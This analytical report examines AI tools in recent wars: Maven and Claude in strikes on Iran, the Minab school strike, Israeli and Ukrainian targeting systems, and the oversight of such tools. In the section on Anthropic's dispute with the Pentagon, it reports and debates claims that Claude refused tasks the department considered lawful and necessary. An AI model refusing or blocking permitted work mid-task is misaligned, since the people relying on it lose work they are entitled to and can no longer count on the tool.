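Mint credits the speed of the attacks to months of planning and a massive build-up of forces as well as to AI. Stealth bombers flew from the United States, fighters took off from Israel and ships launched attack drones. Israel had also been watching Tehran through hacked traffic cameras for years. AI helped Israeli analysts get through the material, but the planning, forces and surveillance did not come from a program that drafts target lists in minutes.

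Maven was available throughout, but only the first day had months of planning behind it, so the pace afterwards suggests how much the preparation mattered. By about the end of the first week, the US count had passed 3,000. If 1,000 of those came on the first day, forces struck roughly 330 a day for the rest of the week. The total later reached 13,000, after 38 days by one count and about a month by O'Connor's, which works out at between 320 and 430 a day after the first week.

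The software probably didn't limit the number of strikes for most of the campaign. Manson says Maven could process 5,000 targets a day with LLMs, more than ten times as many as forces were hitting. Forces can't strike more targets in a day than have been approved, or more than their available aircraft and weapons can reach. For example, if a force can hit 330 targets a day and software raises the number of approved targets from 300 to 900, daily strikes rise by only 10%.

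The longer list could still be valuable because it lets a commander pick the best 330 out of 900. Nobody has published evidence of whether this happened. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them, so commanders may not have been choosing very strictly. He was probably describing the busiest days.

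### Why the number of strikes does not measure accuracy

A missile can land where its operators aimed it and still destroy the wrong building, and that strike is still included in the strike count. CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no accuracy figures to support this.

Cohen describes three stages of the military's battle damage assessment in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. The third stage is much closer to what an evaluator of Maven needs, because it can show that a perfectly executed strike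 was a mistake.

There may be political reasons why so little of this work is public. In 2025, a third-stage analysis by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) found that US strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, contrary to President Trump's claim. Cohen reports that the finding outraged the White House and that the agency's director later lost his job.

Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, writes that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals in the weeks after the first day. That is a good reason to doubt the official description of the campaign as the most precise in history, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate for Maven, because the total covers both American and Israeli action and doesn't separate buildings that were targeted from those next to a target.

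The Pentagon could get a reasonable estimate of how many targets were misidentified by checking a sample. If independent analysts re-examined 300 of the 13,000 targets, chosen at random, and found no misidentified targets, they could be 95% confident that the misidentification rate was below about 1%, or up to 130 targets. Lowering that limit to 13 would require examining about 3,000 targets and finding no mistakes, which is a lot of work but much less than striking 13,000 targets.

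### Threat warnings in two or three seconds

The most specific claim of success comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command. Military Times' *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (2026) reports his testimony at a Senate hearing on May 12. On the first day of the war, the command realised that its MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft were in danger over Iran. National intelligence agencies had information that could help, but it was Top Secret, and somebody had to produce a Secret version before it could go to a cockpit or a drone's ground station. Producing and delivering that version took people 20 to 30 minutes.

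A small team of AI and technology specialists found a faster way to get relevant data to aircrews. Nine crew members used AI "bots" to convert the data to the Secret level and deliver it within two or three seconds. People were on the loop, supervising the process instead of handling each item.

On Conley's figures, delivery became 400 to 900 times as fast. This is a better speed claim than most of those about planning, because it covers the whole process of getting intelligence to the crew who need it. The time saved also matters more than it does in planning. An aircraft flying at 200 miles an hour covers 67 to 100 miles in 20 to 30 minutes, so a warning that takes that long may arrive after the aircraft has flown into range of a missile. In three seconds, the aircraft covers less than 300 yards. Conley didn't say whether two or three seconds is typical or the best case, or how old the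 intelligence is when the timing starts.

He also told senators that the command had "data that indicates that we've saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days, but he gave no number. In his written testimony for the same hearing, *Statement for the Record*, Conley (2026) acknowledges combat losses but does not say how many aircraft the tool saved. No such figure seems to have come out since.

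The number of aircraft saved by the tool would be hard to estimate, even with full access to the data. Suppose 100 crews turned away from a threat after a warning. If each crew would have had a one in ten chance of being shot down by flying on, the tool saved about ten aircraft, not 100. If half of those crews would have seen the threat on their own sensors, it saved about five. The command would have to publish its assumptions along with its total.

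The known aircraft losses don't show whether the tool helped either. By mid-May, Iran had reportedly destroyed some 24 Reapers. It had also shot down an F-15E and an A-10 and badly damaged an F-35A. The tool was in use from the first day of the war, but losses might have been much higher without it. Friendly fire brought down another three F-15s over Kuwait, which warnings about Iranian defences would not have prevented. To separate the tool's effect from other factors, an evaluator could compare losses per flight between crews who received the fast warnings and crews on similar missions who did not.

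The errors would need counting too. A bot might leave out a detail the crew needs, or warn about a launcher that has moved, causing a drone to abandon its task unnecessarily. It might also reveal in the Secret version how an agency obtained the information. Nobody can check an item in two or three seconds, so a person on the loop would usually find such a mistake only after the crew had received the item.

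In his written statement, Conley also claims that another tool, a platform for analysing drone video, has cut the time from detection to engagement "from hours to seconds". A missile can take longer than that to reach its target, so he presumably means the staff work in between. The two tools do different jobs, so evidence for one doesn't apply to the other.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. These figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Cohen reports that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The strike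 killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Just Security, a website on law and national security, says that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years. But the DIA's records still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used those records to set the coordinates without checking whether the records were current.

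An analyst recorded modifications to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises the Bloomberg investigation. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asks why the school stayed on the target list for years after US intelligence had warned that it should come off. If Kaine is right, the problem went beyond where the analyst's note was stored, because somebody received a warning and didn't act on it.

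The Free Press Journal also says that targeting officials used a satellite image that was about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, because an image of that age would date from about 2019, and commercial pictures from 2018 already showed the football field and the bright paint. Either the military's image was older than reported, or it showed signs of a school that nobody recognised.

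Later checks failed as well. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians are and look for less dangerous ways to strike, and that no member of those teams reviewed the site. CNN's sources told Cohen that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency".

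Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but the government has still not publicly accepted blame. The Associated Press (2026), which reconstructed the attack from videos, records and interviews, found no final official account after more than 120 days. An outside general submitted a first version of the investigation in April. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report does not appear to have been released since, so the findings on AI still come from anonymous officials.

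| Question about AI's part | State of the evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did Central Command use Maven to prepare targets for the opening assault? | Yes, by all accounts |
| Did staff rely on it too much? | Officials involved in the inquiry say that some did, and that they expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence |
| Did it shorten the checks? | People familiar with the inquiry say it cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes |
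| Did the software cause the strike? | Palantir denies it and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| Did Claude play a part? | Unknown. CBS News could not verify whether anyone used it for this strike |
| Did an AI system choose to attack the school by itself? | Nothing in the reporting supports this |

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common kind of human mistake. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. These accounts and the later finding of overreliance on AI can both be true. The wrong label was in the database before anyone opened Maven, but people might have caught it if they had not been relying on the software.

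The Bloomberg and CNN accounts also differ on where the failure occurred. Bloomberg's sources say staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. CNN's sources say warnings did appear, but commanders went ahead anyway. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, but doesn't say whether that was Maven. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in another program, or if senior officers dismissed them before the rest of the staff saw the list.

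The right fix depends on whether a warning was missing or overridden. If no warning reached the people preparing the target, better software could help. If commanders saw a warning and overrode it, a clearer one might have changed nothing, and the Pentagon would need a rule about who may override an alert and what they have to check first.

Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that data quality is the government's job. This may well be correct contractually, but the data will go unchecked if the supplier leaves the checking to staff who assume the software does it. A buyer can cheaply reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to list, in writing and on the screen, the checks that the tool does not perform.

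Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that should rule it out. A person familiar with the matter said the functions had already found some anomalies. Figures for how many targets were checked and how many turned out to be wrong, for example five out of 5,000, would give the first public hint of an error rate. Such a finding would also raise the question of why Maven didn't have this check in February.

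Nobody can say yet whether a staff without Maven would have struck the school. They would have had the same database and perhaps the same old image, but they would have worked more slowly, so somebody might have looked again, or the site might have been left off a shorter target list. The Pentagon could test this by putting the original file among 50 others, giving the set to experienced teams with and without Maven, and counting how many in each group find the school. The test would need people who don't recognise Minab, and finding them may now be the hardest part.

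UN-backed investigators have found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike and another on the same day in Lamerd, where tungsten pellets killed 22 people, were war crimes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding. The finding concerns US responsibility, which doesn't depend on whether the mistake began with a person or a program.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

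AI's role in Minab is uncertain, although the harm is clear. Almost the reverse is true of a case in the spring, when US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that officials called off the operation after finding that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The story comes from CNN, which had four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false".

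An analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information and reached a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the answer into the standard format for an intelligence report, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. Commanders therefore saw a document that looked like any other. It isn't clear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, and none of the reports links it to Maven.

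Human review caught the error, but only after aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready. Somebody then examined the report more closely and learned how the analyst had written it. If reports had to state which passages came from AI, reviewers could have questioned those passages on the first reading. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before. The public heard of this one in September, months afterwards and only because people talked to a reporter, so the short list of known AI errors in the war is a poor guide to how many there were.

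### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces also reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. CSIS says they used it through a Palantir system that the reports did not name. CSIS dates the capture to February, which is probably when the news about Claude came out.

The raid is very weak evidence about the tool. There is no public account of what Claude did, which could have been anything from summarising reports to comparing plans. The raid succeeded, but even a method that works only one time in 20 will sometimes work on the first try. Mint describes planning such missions as a job for around 40 specialists, from intelligence officers to logistics managers, and much of the credit presumably belongs to them and to the people who carried out the raid.

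### Whether the tools proved themselves

Officials who think the AI tools helped have a reasonable case. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says one system now does what used to take eight or nine, with people moving detections between them by hand, and he calls the change "revolutionary". US officers told The Wall Street Journal that human analysts can examine at most 4% of the intelligence that comes in. If software can search much of the rest, it may find launchers that no one would have looked for, which would be useful even if planning got no faster. Military leaders also say AI could cut the time it takes to write a mission plan from weeks to days.

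The Pentagon kept using Claude against Iran after declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, which suggests that its staff either found the model valuable or could not quickly do without it. Either explanation would mean that AI had become part of real work, but would not show that the work had improved.

Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, argues that strategic air power failed in Iran even with the help of AI, and he blames the Air Force's obsession with tempo. He calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each would get just under three minutes of thought. The real figure could be much higher if several reviewers worked at once, but his broader argument doesn't depend on this calculation. O'Connor reports that nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz and Khamenei's son was in power.

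But by Arquilla's own account, air power had failed in this way before. If it fails both with and without AI, the failure is weak evidence about the quality of the software. A tool may be excellent at matching missiles to launchers even in a war that missiles can't win. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do.

The war is evidence against the belief that enough speed will produce victory. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success, which the targeting systems do not address. Defenders of the tools can fairly reply that Iran might be stronger today if the strikes had been slower. To support that, they would need to show which strikes changed what Iran could do or was willing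 to do, and the published total of 13,000 targets doesn't identify them.

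## Weighing the evidence from Israel and Ukraine

US forces had 38 days of air strikes on Iran to learn how their tools performed. Israel has used AI for targeting since at least 2021, and Ukraine has relied on its Delta system since the Russian invasion of 2022, so both have had years to find and fix faults. But neither country's experience provides much evidence about software that drafts plans. The best-known Israeli tools propose targets, while Delta shows units what is on the battlefield and helps them divide up the work.

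### Israeli tools for finding targets and planning strikes

The Israeli tool called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites as targets. According to RUSI, a British defence think tank, it processes the drone footage, intercepted communications and other data that the military's targeting directorate collects. Fortune (2024), citing an investigation by the magazines +972 and Local Call, reports that another tool, Lavender, gives each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.

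In the three-site strike, Gospel could have put the bunker on the list, but it would not have calculated that the tanker can refuel only four aircraft. Israel's military makes a similar distinction in its public explanation of the two tools (IDF, 2024), saying that analysts identify potential targets and a broader planning process then assesses "if, how and when" to strike them.

Israel also has planning software, called Fire Factory. According to IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, it was first used in combat in Gaza in 2021 and analysed data to help plan air strikes quickly. It is more similar to Thunderforge than Gospel or Lavender is, but nearly all the published figures are about those two systems.

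### What the Gaza figures measure

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 targets a year before Gospel, 100 in one day with it | Aviv Kochavi, former military chief, on the May 2021 operation | Targets produced, not strikes |
| 15,000 targets in 35 days | The Israeli military, November 2023 | Targets attacked |
| Up to 37,000 people marked by Lavender | Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers | People suspected, not strikes approved |
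| About one identification in ten wrong | The same officers, describing an internal check | Errors among people marked |
| About 20 seconds per target | One of the officers | Human review early in the war |

Kochavi's figures imply a 730-fold increase in target production if Gospel kept up its daily pace all year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that this compares production rates and doesn't show that strikes rose by as much. The comparison also sets one day's output against a yearly average.

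An exchange from the start of the war better shows how quickly approvals grew. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets and the army had fewer than 5,000 approved. If that is right, and all 15,000 targets attacked by November 10 were approved, the army approved more than 10,000 in about 33 days, or over 300 a day. Gospel may have made much of this possible, but the army could also have added analysts or accepted weaker evidence.

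The Lavender figures come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 investigation that relied on six intelligence officers. Fortune could not verify their accounts. Reports often restate the one-in-ten error rate as "90% accuracy", which can mean two different things. A tool that correctly classifies 90% of two million civilians marks 200,000 of them as militants. If instead 90% of the people on a list of 37,000 are militants, the tool has marked 3,700 civilians. The officers' account fits the second meaning.

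Neither version covers where a person is when the bomb falls or who else is in the building. Two sources said that early rules allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative. In 100 such strikes, a one-in-ten error rate would mean ten wrongly identified targets, but the rules would have permitted 1,500 to 2,000 civilian deaths even if Lavender had identified every target correctly.

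The reported reviews were unlikely to catch many errors. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers normally used their 20 seconds per name to check that the marked person was male. That check would find a woman listed by mistake but not a male civilian. Seven reviewers working around the clock could get through 37,000 names in just over a day at 20 seconds per name, but would need 37 days at ten minutes per name.

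The error rate may also have risen during the war. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools, including these two, used approximations and faulty data. Its analysis of military publications describes methods that treat frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious, and people who have fled their homes change both frequently. However, Human Rights Watch could not establish exactly what data Lavender uses. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

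### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF says it is "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. It says Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to investigate, and Lavender is a database that organises existing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says it assesses civilian harm separately for each attack. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it said the tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate.

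The IDF's explanation of what its rules require doesn't alone refute the 20-second claim, because the officers were describing what they did, and an army can rush through a thorough procedure. The IDF updated its explanation in October 2026 but still gives no error rate, review time or share of suggestions that analysts reject. The rejection rate would be especially useful because if, for example, one suggestion in ten is wrong and analysts reject only one in a thousand, their review catches few of the errors.

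### What 2025 and 2026 added

The scale of the destruction is now better known than how the software contributed to it. Ben Daniel cites UN satellite analysis showing damage to about 78% of Gaza's buildings by July 2025, and Health Ministry records of more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Israeli military officials disputed the ministry's figures during the fighting but reportedly accepted a toll of about 70,000 in January 2026.

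Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing and that AI made it possible on this scale. This is hard to establish from the totals, which reflect political orders, rules on civilian deaths and the supply of bombs as well as software. In the cabinet account, Prime Minister Netanyahu says he doesn't care about targets and wants buildings brought down, which does not require AI. Ben Daniel's stronger, narrower argument is that officers can find each of a thousand strikes acceptable without anyone judging their combined effect, and that faster target production makes this more likely.

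Al-Ahed News' *850,000 Marked* reports a rare figure for planning, from a 2026 slide by the Israeli arms company Elbit. Elbit credited Tzayad, the army's digital command system, with more than 20,000 battle plans between October 2023 and the end of 2025, about 25 a day. Elbit also said the system had cut strike coordination from up to 50 minutes to as little as one. Al-Ahed is linked to Hezbollah, Israel's enemy, but the figures are the vendor's own. The report does not define a "battle plan" or give the number that units carried out. The slide also listed 850,000 "targets", but Elbit later said the term meant processed operational data, not actual enemy targets.

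Israel has also acknowledged using AI to plan attacks on Iran. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *이스라엘 “AI로 이란 목표물 공습”···‘AI 전쟁’ 속 민간 피해 우려 목소리* cites a Jerusalem Post interview with the head of Matzpen, the military's AI and data unit. He said the unit had played a central role in prioritizing attack plans and designing the overall air strikes, and that data collection and analysis that once took days now took hours or minutes. The work he described is much closer to operational planning than Gospel's, but he was assessing his own unit, and there is no published figure for how many plans failed or needed changing. Israel and the United States both declined to explain exactly how they were using AI, according to Mint.

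A different Israeli system would be easier to check. Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* describes software that uses data from about 60,000 missile and drone flights to predict where incoming missiles will land and recommend whom to warn. When a missile gets through, the prediction can soon be compared with where it landed, but after a strike on a suspected militant's home, it may never be clear whether he was one.

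### How Delta works and how it grew

In 2014, Ukrainian volunteers were using drones to find targets for artillery, but reports passed through a chain of radio calls and the target had often gone before anyone could fire. The volunteers responded by creating Delta, a shared digital map (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026, *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*). The army largely resisted it until Russia's invasion in 2022. That year, headquarters sent Delta to the southern front when it had "barely been tested in battle" (The Japan Times, 2022). The defence ministry took it over in 2023, and in August 2025 the defence minister signed a decree to put it into use at every level of the armed forces (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU*).

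The map combines reports from drones, satellites, cameras, radio intercepts, soldiers and civilians. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* explains that each object on the map has a classification, an image and details of its source, so a user can contact the person who reported it. Méheut and Konovalova saw an officer open a Russian howitzer's entry, which showed when troops had first spotted the gun and which units had attacked it. In the three-site strike, a planner could use such an entry to see that another unit had already hit the radar.

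Of the tools CSIS describes, Mission Control, a timetable for drone flights, is the closest to a planning tool. Crews enter the time, place and type of mission so that they don't jam one another or compete for the same frequencies. By CSIS's count, they used it to plan about 106,000 missions a month. SPECTR, an AI chatbot, is newer. In August 2026, the head of the ministry's AI centre said commanders would soon be able to test it when planning attacks, so Delta's earlier record can't show how well an LLM plans.

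Front-line users shaped much of Delta. A territorial defence battalion built the system's video-analysis module, which the ministry later improved. Developers issued more than 30 releases in 2022, or about one every 12 days. This pace lets them fix faults quickly but leaves little time to test each version fully.

The published trials were mostly about whether Delta could exchange data with other systems:

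- In 2023, it proved compatible with 15 systems from ten countries.
- At NATO's CWIX exercise in 2024, the Ukrainian team tested it against five data standards in 13 areas, up from one standard in one area in 2019.
- At REPMUS, a naval exercise in Portugal the same year, Ukraine's navy used it to coordinate more than 50 uncrewed craft and vehicles.
- A separate test of information security took a month and a half, Vialko, in *First time in history*, reports.

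These trials are good evidence that Delta can share a picture of the battlefield with allies. They did not test whether the picture was accurate or the plans were good. An exercise in Estonia in 2025 came closer to testing this, because Ukrainian drone units using Delta "decimated" NATO formations in simulations. But the Ukrainian crews also had years of experience in drone warfare, so Delta was only part of the difference.

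### Delta's speed and hit counts

Ukrainian figures for how much time Delta saves range from a few times faster to more than 2,000 times.

| Before Delta | With Delta | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 72 hours | About two minutes | A senior defence official |
| Three days | "A few minutes" | The army's 8th Corps |
| At least 20 minutes | Three to five minutes | A battalion chief of staff |

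Epstein (2025) counts the 72 hours from detecting a target to passing on the data for a strike, while the two minutes seem to include the strike itself. The chief of staff gave Méheut and Konovalova a clearer measure, the time from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds. By his figures, the process became four to seven times as fast. This is probably the most useful estimate for another army, though it is one officer's recollection. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* adds that the corps' claim holds only if a unit with enough drones or shells is in range.

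The defence ministry also publishes hit counts. *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system* reports that monthly confirmed drone strikes rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. The count includes shelters and downed drones as well as soldiers and vehicles, and there is no matching count of misses or strikes on the wrong target. Units earn rewards for confirmed hits, which gives them a reason to report results promptly but may also lead them to choose targets that score well over more important ones.

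Delta's effect on the war is harder to measure. Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues write in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (2025) that the strategic value of such data tools to Ukraine is difficult to determine. Palantir claims that its software drives most Ukrainian targeting, but they note that this claim has had little independent verification. By Ukrainian accounts, Delta has helped bring Russian advances almost to a standstill, but so have the thousands of drones it directs.

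### Comparing the two records

| | Israel | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | No public release schedule for Gospel or Lavender | More than 30 releases in 2022 |
| Feedback from users | Little public evidence from Gaza. By 2026, units could build their own applications | Front-line units request and sometimes build modules |
| Independent access | Anonymous officers and the military's own account | Reporters have watched command posts, but the military supplies the figures |
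| Civilian harm | More than 72,000 recorded deaths in Gaza, which include fighters and can't be divided by tool | No published count for strikes that units coordinated through Delta |

The Israeli entry on applications comes from Al Jazeera's *أسرار "السحابة العسكرية" التي تقود عدوان إسرائيل على لبنان وإيران*, which describes a central military cloud that Israel used in its operations against Iran and Lebanon.

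Ukraine has the better record on feedback, partly because its targets are easier to verify. A drone crew can often see on video whether it hit a howitzer, and the next crew can learn from the result. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where Israel was using its tools, so outsiders can't match specific suggestions to specific strikes. Nobody outside Ukraine's military appears to have published an audit of Delta's errors either, so the lack of a known disaster like Minab is weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

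### How far the lessons carry over

Delta suits a force with many cheap drones. In the attack that Méheut and Konovalova watched, the first drone missed, and the duty officer passed the location and video to two other units so they could try. A plan to hit a bunker with scarce missiles may get only one attempt, so it needs more checking beforehand. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that Ukraine could build its software from scratch around modern sensors, while the United States has to connect decades of older systems. An American command could copy the practice of developing software alongside front-line users much more easily than it could copy the software's speed.

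The value of combat evidence also depends on the opponent. Russia jams drones and attacks networks, so Delta has faced a harder test of lost connections than any tool used only in Gaza. Its servers are abroad, out of reach of Russian strikes, but front-line users depend heavily on Starlink satellite internet. A force whose enemy could disable those satellites would need to test Delta without them.

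Gaza is a small, crowded territory that Israel has watched for years. A tool that works there from intercepted calls and known addresses may do badly where an army has few such records. Much of Ukraine's fighting takes place along a front where two armies face each other, which makes it easier to assume that a moving figure is a soldier. Méheut and Konovalova describe coloured frames on the command post's screens for Russian equipment, Ukrainian forces and cases where the two are hard to tell apart, but mention none for civilians. Before using such a system in a city, a force would have to test how often the system misidentifies civilians as soldiers, and neither Israel nor Ukraine has published that figure.

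## Establishing who checks the tools used in combat

Little is publicly known about who checks the Israeli and Ukrainian tools. In the United States, a planning tool can go through seven checks, from its developer's first test to an inquiry after a strike goes wrong. The people closest to the tool can usually stop using it, but they have the most reason to keep it running. Most of the independent checkers can only report what they find.

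| Check | Powers | Access | Can it stop use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing | Fix a version or hold it back | The code, but not always the classified data | Before delivery, but not on its own authority once troops depend on the tool |
| CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office | Set AI policy and manage Maven | Maven's data, users and contracts | Probably, for Maven |
| Legal review | Advise on whether a weapon or an attack is lawful | What the programme or targeting staff provide | It can block the purchase of a weapon, but a commander decides on each attack |
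| DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office | Approve test plans and report results | The Pentagon's test records | No, though it can hold up full production of a major programme |
| Commander | Reject a plan or restrict the tool | The output and whatever evidence the staff can open | Yes, within the command |
| Congress and GAO | Pass laws, control money and audit | Records and officials, sometimes after a dispute | Congress can, but GAO can't |
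| Investigators | Find out what happened and recommend changes | Logs, files and witnesses | Usually not |

Software that the Pentagon classifies as a weapon or a major programme gets more scrutiny than software it classifies as neither, even if both help decide what to bomb.

### What developers can fix but not switch off

Palantir and the companies behind Maven's language models can test their software before anyone else sees it. They know the code and can run thousands of trials, but they have a commercial reason to deliver on time. The programme office can reject a bad version more easily if the contract sets a standard the software must meet.

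Once troops depend on a tool, its developer has much less freedom to withdraw it. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump orders agencies to make sure that no company can disable such a system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If Palantir discovered during a war that Maven was showing an outdated no-strike list, the company could warn the Pentagon and offer a fix, but it should not be able to shut the system down.

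That is a reasonable rule, since losing a map during a battle could get people killed. But it requires a government official to be available at any hour to act on the warning, and a buyer should ask who that official is.

The memo also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. It calls for publishing them only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see the standard Maven has to meet.

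### Anthropic and the limits a supplier may set

A supplier can also try to limit what a customer does with its product. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

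Anthropic has won one case and lost the other. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the designation under the first law to be "unlawful retaliation". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it and could give no reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its model.

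On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but found that the Pentagon could still reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and covered by the contract.

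Some of the evidence for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was thin. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to push updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had supposedly refused, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissent by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

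The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in work for the department, but it doesn't ban Claude across the federal government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the same power against other American companies whose limits conflict with its operational needs. By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

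Neither ruling settles whether suppliers *should* set limits. The Pentagon has a good argument that the government should decide, because voters can remove a government that misuses its forces but not a software company's board. A commander also has to know before an operation that a tool will do every lawful job the plan needs. That is much harder if Maven runs models from four companies, each with its own conditions.

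People who favour limits can reply that "lawful" is a weak standard for a new technology, particularly when the Pentagon writes many of its own rules. A developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. If the developer states its limits openly, the customer can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon has since done.

Part of the disagreement is about the type of limit. A contract clause doesn't stop the software from working, and a court can settle any dispute about it later, whereas a model trained to refuse certain requests can mistakenly block a lawful task mid-operation. The Pentagon could accept the clause, test the model for refusals and still insist that nobody outside government can change the model without permission.

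Anthropic's two limits would also have allowed most of Maven's work, because a tool that recommends a strike for a person to approve is not a fully autonomous weapon. Whichever side is right, someone still has to check whether the recommendations are good.

### An AI office that checks its own product

Checking the tools used in combat falls partly to the CDAO, which has the main responsibility for AI policy across the department. It also runs Maven, so it is checking its own work. Its policy role has also changed. GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* notes that under the January strategy, "responsible AI" means using models free from usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications.

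The office has few people to do the checking. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). That month, the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the division. The services and agencies do most of the detailed work, so the division's workload is lighter than this ratio would suggest. But 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April.

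The council where officials are meant to solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO this was because of other work, including guidance on generative AI, which was arguably more urgent. During the gap, four parts of the department had difficulties that more collaboration could have eased.

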